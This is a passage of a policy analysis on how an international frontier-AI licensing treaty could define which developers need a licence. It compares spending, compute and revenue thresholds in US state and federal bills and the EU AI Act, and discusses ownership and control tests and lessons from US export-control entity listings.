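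Illinois has also approved a frontier AI law, SB 315. CSIS describes its duties as similar to California's and New York's, plus compulsory outside evaluation. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has similar duties but a different test for who must follow them. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if their developer had spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the aim is to catch systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. An earlier draft of New York's law had a comparable rule for distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones. Legislators dropped the rule, probably because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

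The FRONTIER Act spreads its spending test for large developers over three years, so a developer could meet it by spending an average of $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. To qualify as large, it must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company that spends heavily on smaller models would not qualify. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, told Ripon Advance that tying coverage to research spending would spare start-ups (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

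A regulator in the Commerce Department would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires the regulator to take account of more efficient algorithms. If such algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the thresholds would need to be lower, and only Congress could lower them.

The bill would also override closely related state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists those of California, New York and Illinois. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee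 this Summer*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Three developers under three tests

Three imaginary developers show how much the choice of test matters. All three operate in California, sell general-purpose models in the EU and have no affiliates.

| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
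|---|---|---|---|
| A spends $3 billion a year on frontier research | Yes | Only if it has at least started to train a model above 10^26 FLOP | Full duties only if a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the AI Office designates one |
| B is a start-up with a 2×10^26 FLOP model and $100 million of revenue | No, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year | Yes, but not as a large developer | Yes, with full duties |
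| C spends $200 million a year and has a 5×10^25 FLOP model | No | No | Yes, with full duties |

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. If renting one costs $2 an hour and a training run achieves 40% of full speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

Developer A could afford about twenty runs of that size a year, so in practice all three tests would probably cover it. But if A spent its money on many small models, or on methods that rely on inference compute, only the spending test would be sure to cover it. This is the case Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind.

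Developer B's model would cost about $280 million to train, nearly three times its revenue, so investors must be paying for most of it. SB 53 imposes some duties on every frontier developer, although CSIS treats it as covering only those with at least $500 million in revenue. B would therefore have to report serious incidents, for example, but would not need to publish the full safety framework that California requires of large developers. This is a poor result for a treaty concerned with catastrophic risk, because B has trained a model with twice the compute of California's threshold, and having few customers does not make the model safer.

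Developer C meets neither American test. Yet if the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year, its 5×10^25 FLOP model could be as capable as one that took 4.5×10^26 FLOP to train two years earlier. C is not a leader, because frontier models will have improved in that time, but the older model would have been well above California's threshold.

The EU's rules cover C, but they also cover many more developers. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26, all from xAI or OpenAI. Google and Anthropic are probably missing from the top group because outsiders know little about their training, not because they use less compute.

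Under the FRONTIER Act, C would again not be covered. B would count as a frontier developer, and as a large one if it had spent $1 billion over three years. A would be covered only if it had a model above 10^26 operations. If it did, and had spent $3 billion in each of those years, its $9 billion total would make it a large developer, just short of the threshold for very large.

### Choosing criteria for a treaty

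SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can check. Treaty negotiators could usefully ask the same questions, though outside checking is much harder across borders.

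Planned spending gives advance notice, since companies set budgets before they start work, but it is a less reliable measure of how much research a developer does. A developer that owns its chips may report lower costs than a rival that rents the same computing power from a cloud company, because the rental price includes the cloud company's profit. The FRONTIER Act counts spending regardless of how a company treats it in its accounts, which prevents some accounting tricks but does not remove this difference between owning and renting.

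The parties to a treaty would also have to choose a currency for the threshold. A Chinese developer that spends 7.2 billion yuan a year is above a $1 billion threshold at seven yuan to the dollar but below it at 7.3, even if its work has not changed. Averaging the exchange rate over several years would help. The parties could also state the amount in special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies that nuclear liability treaties already use. They would also need to adjust the figure for inflation.

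Differences in purchasing power are harder to deal with, because engineers' pay varies much more between countries than the price of chips. Suppose an American developer spends $1 billion, 70% of it on computing and 30% on staff. In a country where salaries were half as high, the same work would cost $850 million and would not meet the test. Converting the whole budget at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, would overcorrect, because the developer buys its chips at world prices. The parties could adjust only the wage bill, but they would then have to agree on what counts as wages, and some developers pay staff largely in shares.

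Secrecy is probably the most serious objection to a treaty that uses spending to decide who needs a licence. Private companies need not publish detailed research budgets, and a government may want to hide what a developer it favours spends. An international body could ask for audited accounts, but it would have to trust the auditors. Data centres are easier to find and their electricity use is easier to estimate, so a test based on compute has an advantage in a treaty that it lacks in a purely national law.

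Computing power can also be compared across countries without an exchange rate. A treaty could avoid some of the problems with per-model thresholds by counting all the computing power that an organisation uses for AI research in a year, including experiments, failed runs and inference. On the assumptions above, $1 billion would rent enough chips for about 7×10^26 operations. An annual threshold would cover a developer that trains hundreds of small models, and a developer could not avoid it by splitting one run into several. The parties would still have to separate research from ordinary service to customers and revise the threshold as algorithms improved.

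Revenue seems the weakest of the financial tests. A laboratory funded by investors or a state may have none, however dangerous its work, and the previous year's figure can badly understate the size of a fast-growing developer. California uses revenue to decide who should carry the heavier duties, presumably because it is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff.

The parties care most about capability, but a model's capabilities may become clear too late to decide who needs a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a test based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This would matter less if a government institute did the testing, although the institute would need access to the models. Capability may be better used to bring in a small developer that the numerical tests have missed, much as the EU can designate a model below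 10^25 FLOP. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered. California's legislature later acknowledged this danger in SB 53 but left it to future legislation.

A licence has to come before the work, so some test of intention is unavoidable. But an intention to build a frontier model would be far too vague as the only criterion, because it would cover ambitious students with no money and miss any company that denied its plans. SB 53 refers to the computing power a developer "intends to use", and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample includes planned spending. Orders for chips, contracts with data centres and presentations to investors would be evidence of such plans. A test based on what a developer could foresee, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of research, would also spare officials from proving what the developer's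 founders privately wanted.

Who needs a licence depends heavily on whether a treaty requires developers to meet all of its criteria or any one of them. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers apply only to developers that meet the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, so a developer can avoid them by staying below any one. It seems safer to require a licence for either high planned spending or high annual compute, with a power to designate smaller developers on evidence of dangerous capability. The parties should be able to lower the thresholds as well as raise them. Developers such as C could just register at first, perhaps at the EU's level of 10^25 FLOP. Registering too many companies is a small burden, but making all of them wait for permission would delay a lot of harmless work.

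## Tests of ownership and control

A test based on spending, computing power or revenue works only if the authority knows which companies' figures to add together. The law treats each company as a separate person, and a developer can set up a new one within days for a small fee. If three companies with the same owner each spent $400 million a year on frontier research, none would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test, even though their combined spending would be $1.2 billion. They would need a licence only if the treaty counted them as one developer.

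The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The three companies would be affiliates because one owner controls them all. But the law's definitions do not include one of control. A start-up might have trained a model above California's threshold, have $100 million of revenue and have sold 30% of its shares to a technology giant. If 30% amounts to control, the giant's revenue is added to its own and the start-up has all the duties of a large frontier developer, most of which it would not otherwise have.

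American securities regulation usually defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means, and a Californian court could borrow that definition. Courts in different countries might well interpret an undefined term differently, so a treaty needs its own definition.

### Counting shares

The simplest test is to set a percentage of ownership. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets global standards against money laundering. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines beneficial owners as the natural persons who ultimately own or control a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. The definition includes anyone with "ultimate effective control" of a company. Because only a human being can qualify, investigators must follow a chain of companies until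 they reach a person.

Countries may identify beneficial owners by their shareholdings, using a threshold of no more than 25%, and can set a lower one for riskier industries. At 25%, a company with five equal shareholders has no beneficial owner by shareholding, since each holds only 20%. Officials must then look for anyone who controls the company by other means. If they find nobody, banks and others with a duty to check record the name of a senior manager, which gives investigators a contact.

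A 25% ownership threshold suits a register of owners, where listing too many people does little harm. It would be a poor rule for deciding which developers' research budgets to add together. Three rival developers would count as one if the same investor held a quarter of the shares in each, even if they shared no staff, code or plans.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of the people and companies on its sanctions list. Under its 50 Percent Rule, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, the freeze extends to any entity in which listed persons together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. It does not extend to an entity in which they own less, even if they control it in some other way. The Commerce Department adopted the same threshold for export controls in its 2025 Affiliates Rule.

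OFAC chose a clear threshold so that banks and exporters could apply it themselves, but they still have to find out who owns their customers. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, Microsoft paid a settlement in 2023 partly because its screening missed companies that were not on OFAC's list but were mostly owned by people who were.

### When 49% is also 55%

Indirect ownership can produce two different percentages from the same facts. Suppose company A owns 40% of developer D and 60% of company B, which owns 15% of D.

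- Multiplying through the chain gives A 40% + (60% × 15%) = 49% of D.
- Counting all of B's stake, because A owns most of B, gives A 40% + 15% = 55% of D.

Under a 50% rule, D belongs to A's group by the full count but not by multiplication. If A, B and D each spend $400 million on frontier research, the group under multiplication is only A and B, which together spend $800 million and need no licence. Under the full count, the group also includes D, so it spends $1.2 billion and needs a licence.

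Both sums are correct but measure different things. Multiplication gives A's share of D's profits. If D paid out $100 million in dividends and B passed its share on to its own shareholders, A would receive $49 million. The full count gives the votes A controls, since A's majority in B normally lets it decide how B votes all of its shares in D. OFAC uses the full count. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation multiplies ownership interests, although it has separate provisions on control.

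The full count is better for licensing because the authority wants to know who can give D instructions. Multiplication also understates control through a long chain. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another company that owns 51% of a developer has a claim to only about 13% of the developer's profits, but can outvote all the other owners at each level.

Neither method deals with an owner who stays just below the threshold. A could sell 6% of D to a friend and reduce its full count to 49%. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) addresses transfers like this, in which an owner gives up property only on paper. The Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin, for example, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. The United States put the company and the foundations on its sanctions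 list in 2024, on the ground that Potanin controlled them. OFAC's warning signs include a sale to a relative, an unrealistic price, a transfer close to the date of listing and a former owner who still takes part in decisions.

Davis Polk objects that this guidance blurs the line between ownership and control without explaining how anyone could clear a suspicious transaction. Rich families also set up trusts for innocent reasons. The objection is fair for banks, which have to judge thousands of customers and may pay a large penalty for a mistake. A licensing authority could use a less precise test, because it would have only a few applicants and could withhold a licence until the applicant had answered its questions.

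### Control in fact

Accountants have long needed such a test, because a parent company must combine its subsidiaries' accounts with its own. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) brought the international standard on this, IFRS 10, into EU law. An investor controls a company under IFRS 10 if it meets three conditions:

- It has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, which can include research and setting budgets.
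- Its own returns vary with the company's performance.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

No fixed percentage of votes determines whether an investor has power. An investor with 48% has power if thousands of others hold no more than 1% each and have no arrangement to act together. An investor with 45% does not have power if two others hold 26% each, because together they can outvote it. An investor with 40% may have power through a contractual right to appoint and dismiss the managers and set their pay, even if it has never used that right. Company A might therefore control developer D through its direct 40% alone, and the choice between 49% and 55% would not matter.

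Vetoes are harder to assess. *Appendix B -- Application guidance*, from the Australian Accounting Standards Board's (AASB) version of the standard, separates protective rights from power. Protective rights concern fundamental changes or exceptional circumstances. A minority investor's right to approve new share issues or unusually large capital spending is a typical example, and it does not give the investor control. However, a veto over the company's main activities can prevent another shareholder from having control.

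An accountant might well class a veto over a $1 billion training run as protective, because it concerns unusually large spending. For a licensing authority, whether to go ahead with that run may be the company's most important decision of the year. A treaty should therefore define control in terms of decisions about training, security and release, rather than just copy the accounting standard.

FATF lists further ways to control a company without many shares, such as special voting rights, debt that converts into shares and family connections. It concedes that these are harder to detect. They are also easier to dispute, because a government that wanted to protect a national champion could argue for a different reading of the contracts.

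### The company at the top

Another approach is to test where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. American export controls on advanced chips have used this test since 2023. They apply to any company that has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent does. The controls therefore still apply when a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore orders the chips and receives them there.

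This test helps decide which government should license a group, but it does not establish who belongs to it. It also depends on what counts as a headquarters. A company might be registered in the Cayman Islands, hold board meetings in Singapore and employ nearly all its engineers in Hangzhou. Companies can also move their headquarters, as Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, did from China to Singapore in 2025.

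The most robust way to define a developer's location is probably by where the people who decide on training runs normally work. Registering an address abroad costs very little, but moving senior researchers and their families is expensive and hard to hide.

### How four real structures fare

Leading developers have unusual structures, partly because several of their founders wanted investors' money without giving investors the final say.

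| Developer | Who owns more than half | Who chooses the leadership | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI Foundation | United States |
| Anthropic | Nobody | Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority of the board | United States |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, through other companies | Liang | China |
| Chinese internet group with a variable-interest entity | Chinese citizens, who hold the entity's shares | An offshore listed company, by contract | China |

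OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. At the time, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept a 26% stake, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%, according to American Bazaar. Microsoft's filing for the last quarter of 2025, summarised by Game Industry Library (2026), also gave its stake as about 27%. These figures count convertible holdings as shares, and any shares OpenAI has issued since will have reduced them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the restructuring had left the foundation in control. The foundation's holding at the end of 2025 was about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

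Microsoft thus had a slightly larger stake than the foundation, which controls OpenAI through its right to appoint and remove directors. No shareholder meets a 50% ownership test, but both the foundation and Microsoft meet a 25% test. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to just over 4% of the existing ones and the foundation bought none, the foundation would fall below 25% and still choose the whole board. That is quite likely to happen if OpenAI goes public. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion and reported that Anthropic was also moving towards a listing.

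Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under the design it published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which is meant to keep them independent. But IFRS 10 requires a controller's returns to vary with the company's performance, so the trust would probably not count as a parent, even if it elected a majority of the board. Whether the controller profits is irrelevant to a treaty. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the authority would need to read the trust's terms as well as a list of shareholders.

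DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang co-founded, and news reports often describe the fund as its parent. However, company records from 2024 reportedly showed that Liang held about 84% of DeepSeek through two shell companies. This suggests that the fund and the developer are closer to sister companies, both controlled by one person. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and a treaty that traced control only up to the highest organisation could leave out that computing power. To include it, the treaty should trace control up to the natural person at the top.

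Chinese internet groups use variable-interest entities because China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses. A group such as Alibaba or Baidu typically has a listed company in the Cayman Islands that foreigners can invest in, while Chinese citizens own the company that holds the restricted licences. Through a Chinese subsidiary, the listed company signs contracts that give it the licensed company's profits, its shareholders' votes and an option to buy their shares. The listed company owns no shares in the licensed company, but accountants normally treat the licensed company as part of the group.

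An ownership test would treat the two companies as separate entities, while a control test would treat them as one for as long as the contracts hold. A Chinese court might refuse to enforce the contracts, which would return control to the registered shareholders. A developer with this structure should therefore have to declare both its ownership and its control.

### Does a cloud supplier control its customer?

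A developer that trains all its models in one company's data centres is in a weak position in any dispute with that company. Under IFRS 10, reliance on an investor for critical services suggests that the investor may have more than a passive interest. Together with other rights, this reliance can support a finding of power, but it does not necessarily prove power by itself. FATF takes a similar view of banks, which rarely control a company just because they lend to it.

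OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their ties in 2025. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. The deal also ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, according to Fortune (2025). Dependence on this scale is mutual, because a supplier that has built data centres for one huge customer cannot easily do without that customer.

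In general, a supplier that can switch off a developer's chips can stop its work but cannot tell it what to train. Treating dependence as control would also make Google DeepMind and Anthropic a single developer, though few people would see them that way. Google owns DeepMind and supplies computing power to Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals. Court filings from early 2025 reportedly showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seats.

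A rebuttable presumption of control seems better than a flat rule. An investor that owns at least 25% of a developer and supplies most of its computing power could be required to show that it does not control the developer. Microsoft might have to show this for OpenAI, depending on its current stake in the company and how much computing power OpenAI now gets from other suppliers.

A partner may have access to a developer's technology without controlling the developer. Fortune reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including any artificial general intelligence, until 2032. If that access extends to the weights of a frontier model, Microsoft should have its own duty to protect them, whoever controls OpenAI.

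### Shell companies in court

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be obvious if a developer divides its spending among many companies, and they point out that American law already has four ways to deal with such tricks. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable for a company they have misused. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law treats separate businesses as one employer if they form an integrated enterprise, and banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control.

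The court cases they cite are less reassuring than the list. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided the fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court refused to make the owner personally liable on the facts alleged. In *Owens Corning* (2005), an appeals court overturned an order to pool the assets of related companies. American judges treat both remedies as exceptional and usually apply them after somebody has suffered a loss, which is too late for a licence required before a developer starts training.

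The labour and banking tests fit licensing much better. The labour case Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, from 1965, concerned a radio station that was too small by itself to come before the federal labour board. The Supreme Court counted the station together with its sister stations because it regarded them as one enterprise, based mainly on their shared operations, management, ownership and control of labour relations. A licensing authority could similarly ask whether several AI companies share code, chips and senior researchers.

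Under the stricter test in American banking law, a company controls a bank if it has 25% of any class of voting shares, if it can choose most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. If Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI were voting shares in a bank, Microsoft would count as controlling the bank even if a foundation appointed the board. Two organisations can therefore legally control the same company. That may be acceptable for AI too, provided that the parties use the test to decide who must answer questions and not to add Microsoft's entire research budget to OpenAI's.

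Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that evasion would be obvious within the United States. People would soon notice if three companies in San Francisco had the same chief scientist. But each company would be below the threshold, so the authority would have to watch every firm that spends a few hundred million dollars, not just the five to ten leaders.

### When the register is in another country

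Obvious evasion is also harder to prove abroad. The authority may notice a large data centre but have no document showing who owns the company using it. When FATF published its guidance in 2023, only 9% of countries had met its standard for effectively preventing the misuse of companies, and fewer than half had rules that were largely adequate as written.

The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in November 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it in March 2025. Officials can still consult many registers, but FATF's standards guarantee access mainly to authorities that fight money laundering and terrorist financing. An AI licensing authority might not have access unless the treaty granted it.

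Suppose company B is in a country with a closed register. Developer D's shareholder list shows A with 40% and B with 15%, but not that A owns most of B. Officials would conclude that A has 40%, whether they used multiplication or the full count. They could ask A about its subsidiaries if A was in their own country or had applied for a licence. If A was abroad and refused to answer, they would need help from its government.

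Under Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which takes effect in January 2027, a large frontier developer cannot operate in the state without a current disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5%, or did so in the previous five years. The developer must file again every two years, or sooner if it transfers a model or the information materially changes.

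The list of former owners is a good idea because it would reveal a stake sold shortly before applying. But a publicly traded company need only name owners with at least 50%. On the 2025 figures, OpenAI would have to name the foundation and Microsoft while it is private, but neither once it was listed. American securities law already makes large shareholders of listed companies disclose their stakes, which may explain the looser rule, but a treaty could not assume that every country does the same. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

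### What a treaty definition would need

A workable definition would combine a fixed percentage, which companies can apply themselves, with a test of control for the structures that a percentage misses. It would need at least these elements:

- One company belongs to another's group if the other owns 50% or more of it, counting in full any stake held through a majority-owned company.
- It also belongs if the other can choose most of its directors or decide what it trains, how it protects its models or when it releases them, whether through votes, contracts or informal influence. The controller need not profit from this.
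- Companies with the same controller form one group, even if the controller is a natural person, a trust or a foundation.
- An owner of 25% or more must disclose its rights. If it also supplies most of the developer's money or computing power, it must show that it does not control the developer.
- Ordinary loans, supply contracts and protections for minority investors do not amount to control by themselves.
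- The group adds up its spending and computing power but leaves out payments between its own members. Otherwise, if one company paid another $400 million for research, the same work could count twice.
- The applicant must provide a full ownership chart with supporting documents, including recent former owners, and report changes promptly. If it cannot or will not show who controls it, it gets no licence.

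The last requirement is the best answer to closed registers, because the authority can withhold a licence without seeing foreign records. But it doesn't help with developers that never apply. To find them, the parties would need cloud companies and chip suppliers to ask their large customers for the same chart.

The parties to an agreement would also need a way to settle disputes, since governments may disagree about whether two companies belong to the same group. The parties could let any member challenge a finding before a neutral panel and treat the companies as one until the panel decided. Developers would dislike this, but treating the companies as separate in the meantime would reward governments for delaying.

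## How export-control lists handle affiliates and renamed firms

The United States has applied rules to named companies for years, and companies have avoided them by using subsidiaries or renting what they may not buy. Its Entity List names foreign organisations, including several Chinese AI developers, that nobody may supply with certain American technology without a licence. The list limits what these developers can buy, not what they may train, so it is only partly comparable to a developer licence. But it does show how well a rule about particular organisations works when they have a strong reason to evade it.

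### How a company gets on the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List, which began in 1997 as a measure against nuclear proliferation and now covers much more. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the current test for listing an organisation. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

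A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations are on the list. It needs a majority to add an organisation but a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so any single department can block a removal or change.

Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. These rules also apply to many products made abroad with American parts or know-how. Americans can usually still buy the listed company's products. Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. According to BIS (2025), officials generally start from a presumption of denial, though an exporter can always apply.

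Entries also give known aliases and addresses. A company that changes its name remains the same legal person, so the restrictions still apply. But an exporter who searches for the new name may find nothing until BIS updates the entry. Read literally, the voting rules make that update harder than a new listing, because changing an entry requires a unanimous vote.

In June 2024 BIS also began to list some addresses without naming the companies there, starting with eight in Hong Kong that it associated with shell companies. Exporters need a licence to supply any company at a listed address, even if BIS has not identified that company. This helps against a firm that sets up dozens of shell companies through the same agent, but it stops working if the agent moves to another office.

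The list's biggest gap concerns subsidiaries. Under the traditional "legally distinct" standard, the restrictions cover a listed company's branches but not a subsidiary that is a separate legal person. Even a wholly owned subsidiary is free to buy until BIS lists it too. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, relied on this standard when it prepared to sell shares in 2021, telling investors that its 2019 listing applied only to the group's Beijing company.

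### Chasing subsidiaries

BIS tried to be thorough with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but needed three rounds over fifteen months to name 152 affiliates of one of the most closely watched companies in the world. It listed Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States in May 2019, then added 46 more in August 2019 and another 38 a year later, including several of Huawei's cloud businesses.

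Short of components for its phones, Huawei announced in November 2020 that it would sell its Honor brand to a group of dealers and a company backed by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei said it would keep no shares and have no say in management. Honor could soon buy American chips again, and in 2021 a group of Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to add it to the export-control list. That September, The Washington Post reported that the Defense and Energy departments were in favour while Commerce and State were against. Listing required a majority, so the tie kept Honor off the list.

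Whether that was a failure depends on the list's purpose. A genuine sale achieved much of that purpose if the aim was to deprive Huawei of revenue and technology, but defeated it if the aim was to keep American chips from the engineers who had worked for Huawei.

Inspur is one of the world's largest makers of AI servers. BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, on 2 March 2023 for acquiring American products to support China's military modernisation, but did not list six of the group's subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, until 25 March 2025. For just over two years, the group's main server business could deal with American suppliers that its parent could not, although the general controls on advanced chips still applied.

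A company with no formal link to a listed one can avoid restrictions for even longer. BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in June 2019. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, some former Sugon executives started a new server company, Nettrix, within about six months. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after it was founded.

These cases suggest that a company can create a substitute in months while the government takes years to respond. But they are a handful of well-known examples, and reporters and officials notice the substitutes that succeed. No one seems to have systematically measured how quickly listed firms adopt new names or start buying through unlisted affiliates. This would be difficult to measure because the most successful evasions go undetected.

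### Did listed AI developers fall behind?

BIS listed Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of large language models, and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025. BIS said Zhipu's AI research was advancing China's military modernisation, which the company disputed. In July 2025 Zhipu adopted the name Z.ai for its international business, but the listing still applied. That month it released GLM-4.5, then among the strongest models with freely downloadable weights. It sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and released GLM-5 the next month, so the listing does not seem to have stopped it from raising money or developing models.

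The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, to the list in March 2025, accusing it of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The academy called the decision baseless and asked the department to withdraw it. It released a new multimodal model, Emu3.5, that October.

Neither organisation stopped producing serious models after it was listed, but it is hard to say how they would have done otherwise. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to every company based in China, listed or not. DeepSeek was not on the list when its R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, and it faced the same chip controls as Zhipu. Listing mostly added restrictions on less advanced products, plus any business a developer lost because foreign partners became nervous.

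A simple comparison of listed and unlisted developers would also mislead. Officials are more likely to list developers they think are capable, so if listed developers were ahead, that might just reflect how officials chose them. The evidence does not show that listing was useless, but it gives little reason to expect that listing a developer will stop it from training frontier models.

### The Affiliates Rule

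BIS moved to close the subsidiary gap on 29 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any foreign company in which they together owned at least 50%, directly or through other companies. If a buyer had several listed owners, the strictest of their licensing terms applied. The committee could exempt a harmless affiliate, but only if the affiliate requested it.

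BIS said it made the change because listed companies could create new firms to deceive exporters, and officials then spent a lot of time writing further rules to name those firms. Under the Affiliates Rule, a new subsidiary would be restricted from its first day.

Much of the work moved from the government to exporters. They had an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned their customers and could be liable for a forbidden sale even if they had made an honest mistake. If an exporter knew that a listed company had a stake in a customer but not how large it was, the exporter had to find out, find an exemption or apply for a licence. A large minority stake or shared directors called for further checks. BIS admitted that the government's public screening list would no longer be complete and pointed exporters to commercial databases.

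WireScreen, which sells ownership data, estimated that the rule would raise the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300 to around 20,000. BIS expected only about 245 more licence applications a year. Both figures could be right, because many of the 20,000 buy nothing that needs a licence, and exporters who expect a refusal may drop the customer rather than apply.

The rule would still have missed some important cases. It would not have covered Honor, because Huawei had sold its whole stake. In 2024 investigators found that Huawei's AI processors contained chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another Chinese firm, Sophgo. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei, and no public evidence shows that Huawei owned half of Sophgo. BIS could restrict Sophgo only by listing it by name, which it did in January 2025.

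### An entity rule as a bargaining chip

The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. On 30 October 2025, after trade talks with China, the United States announced that it would pause the rule for a year. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The US suspension took effect on 10 November and covered every country, so subsidiaries of listed Russian companies also benefited.

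The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return until 10 January 2027. The extension notice does not mention China or give any reason for the delay. In it, BIS says it has not yet considered the public comments on the original rule and will take them into account in later rulemaking.

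DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the US extension to the trade truce with China in its headline. China soon granted a similar extension, and each gave the other side about two more months. 王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, reported that China would hold off until 27 January 2027 on restrictions that include a near-ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

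BIS had justified the rule as necessary for national security, and it did not say in the suspension notices that the danger had passed. The government gave getting rare earths a higher priority. That may have been a sensible trade, since American factories need them, but it shows that a safety rule can be traded away when one government can suspend it alone. Exporters also had to prepare for a rule that took effect, was suspended, was due to return and then did not, so some will probably wait until the last moment to prepare next time.

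Members of a licensing agreement would face the same temptation. A government might offer to overlook an unlicensed developer in exchange for lower tariffs, which would suit both sides but leave everyone else bearing the risk. The agreement could make this harder by requiring the consent of the other parties, or a published finding on safety, before any member waived the licence requirement. It could not rule out such deals entirely, because a government that wanted to overlook a developer could still inspect it less often.

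### Renting instead of buying

Even a perfect list of affiliates would not have prevented remote access to controlled chips. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. Chinese developers, including listed ones, could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the list since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips.

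The controls on buying chips were already broader than the list, because they applied to companies whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. In May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this headquarters test still applied. Exporters had been unsure because a 2025 rule had moved the test to another part of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule.

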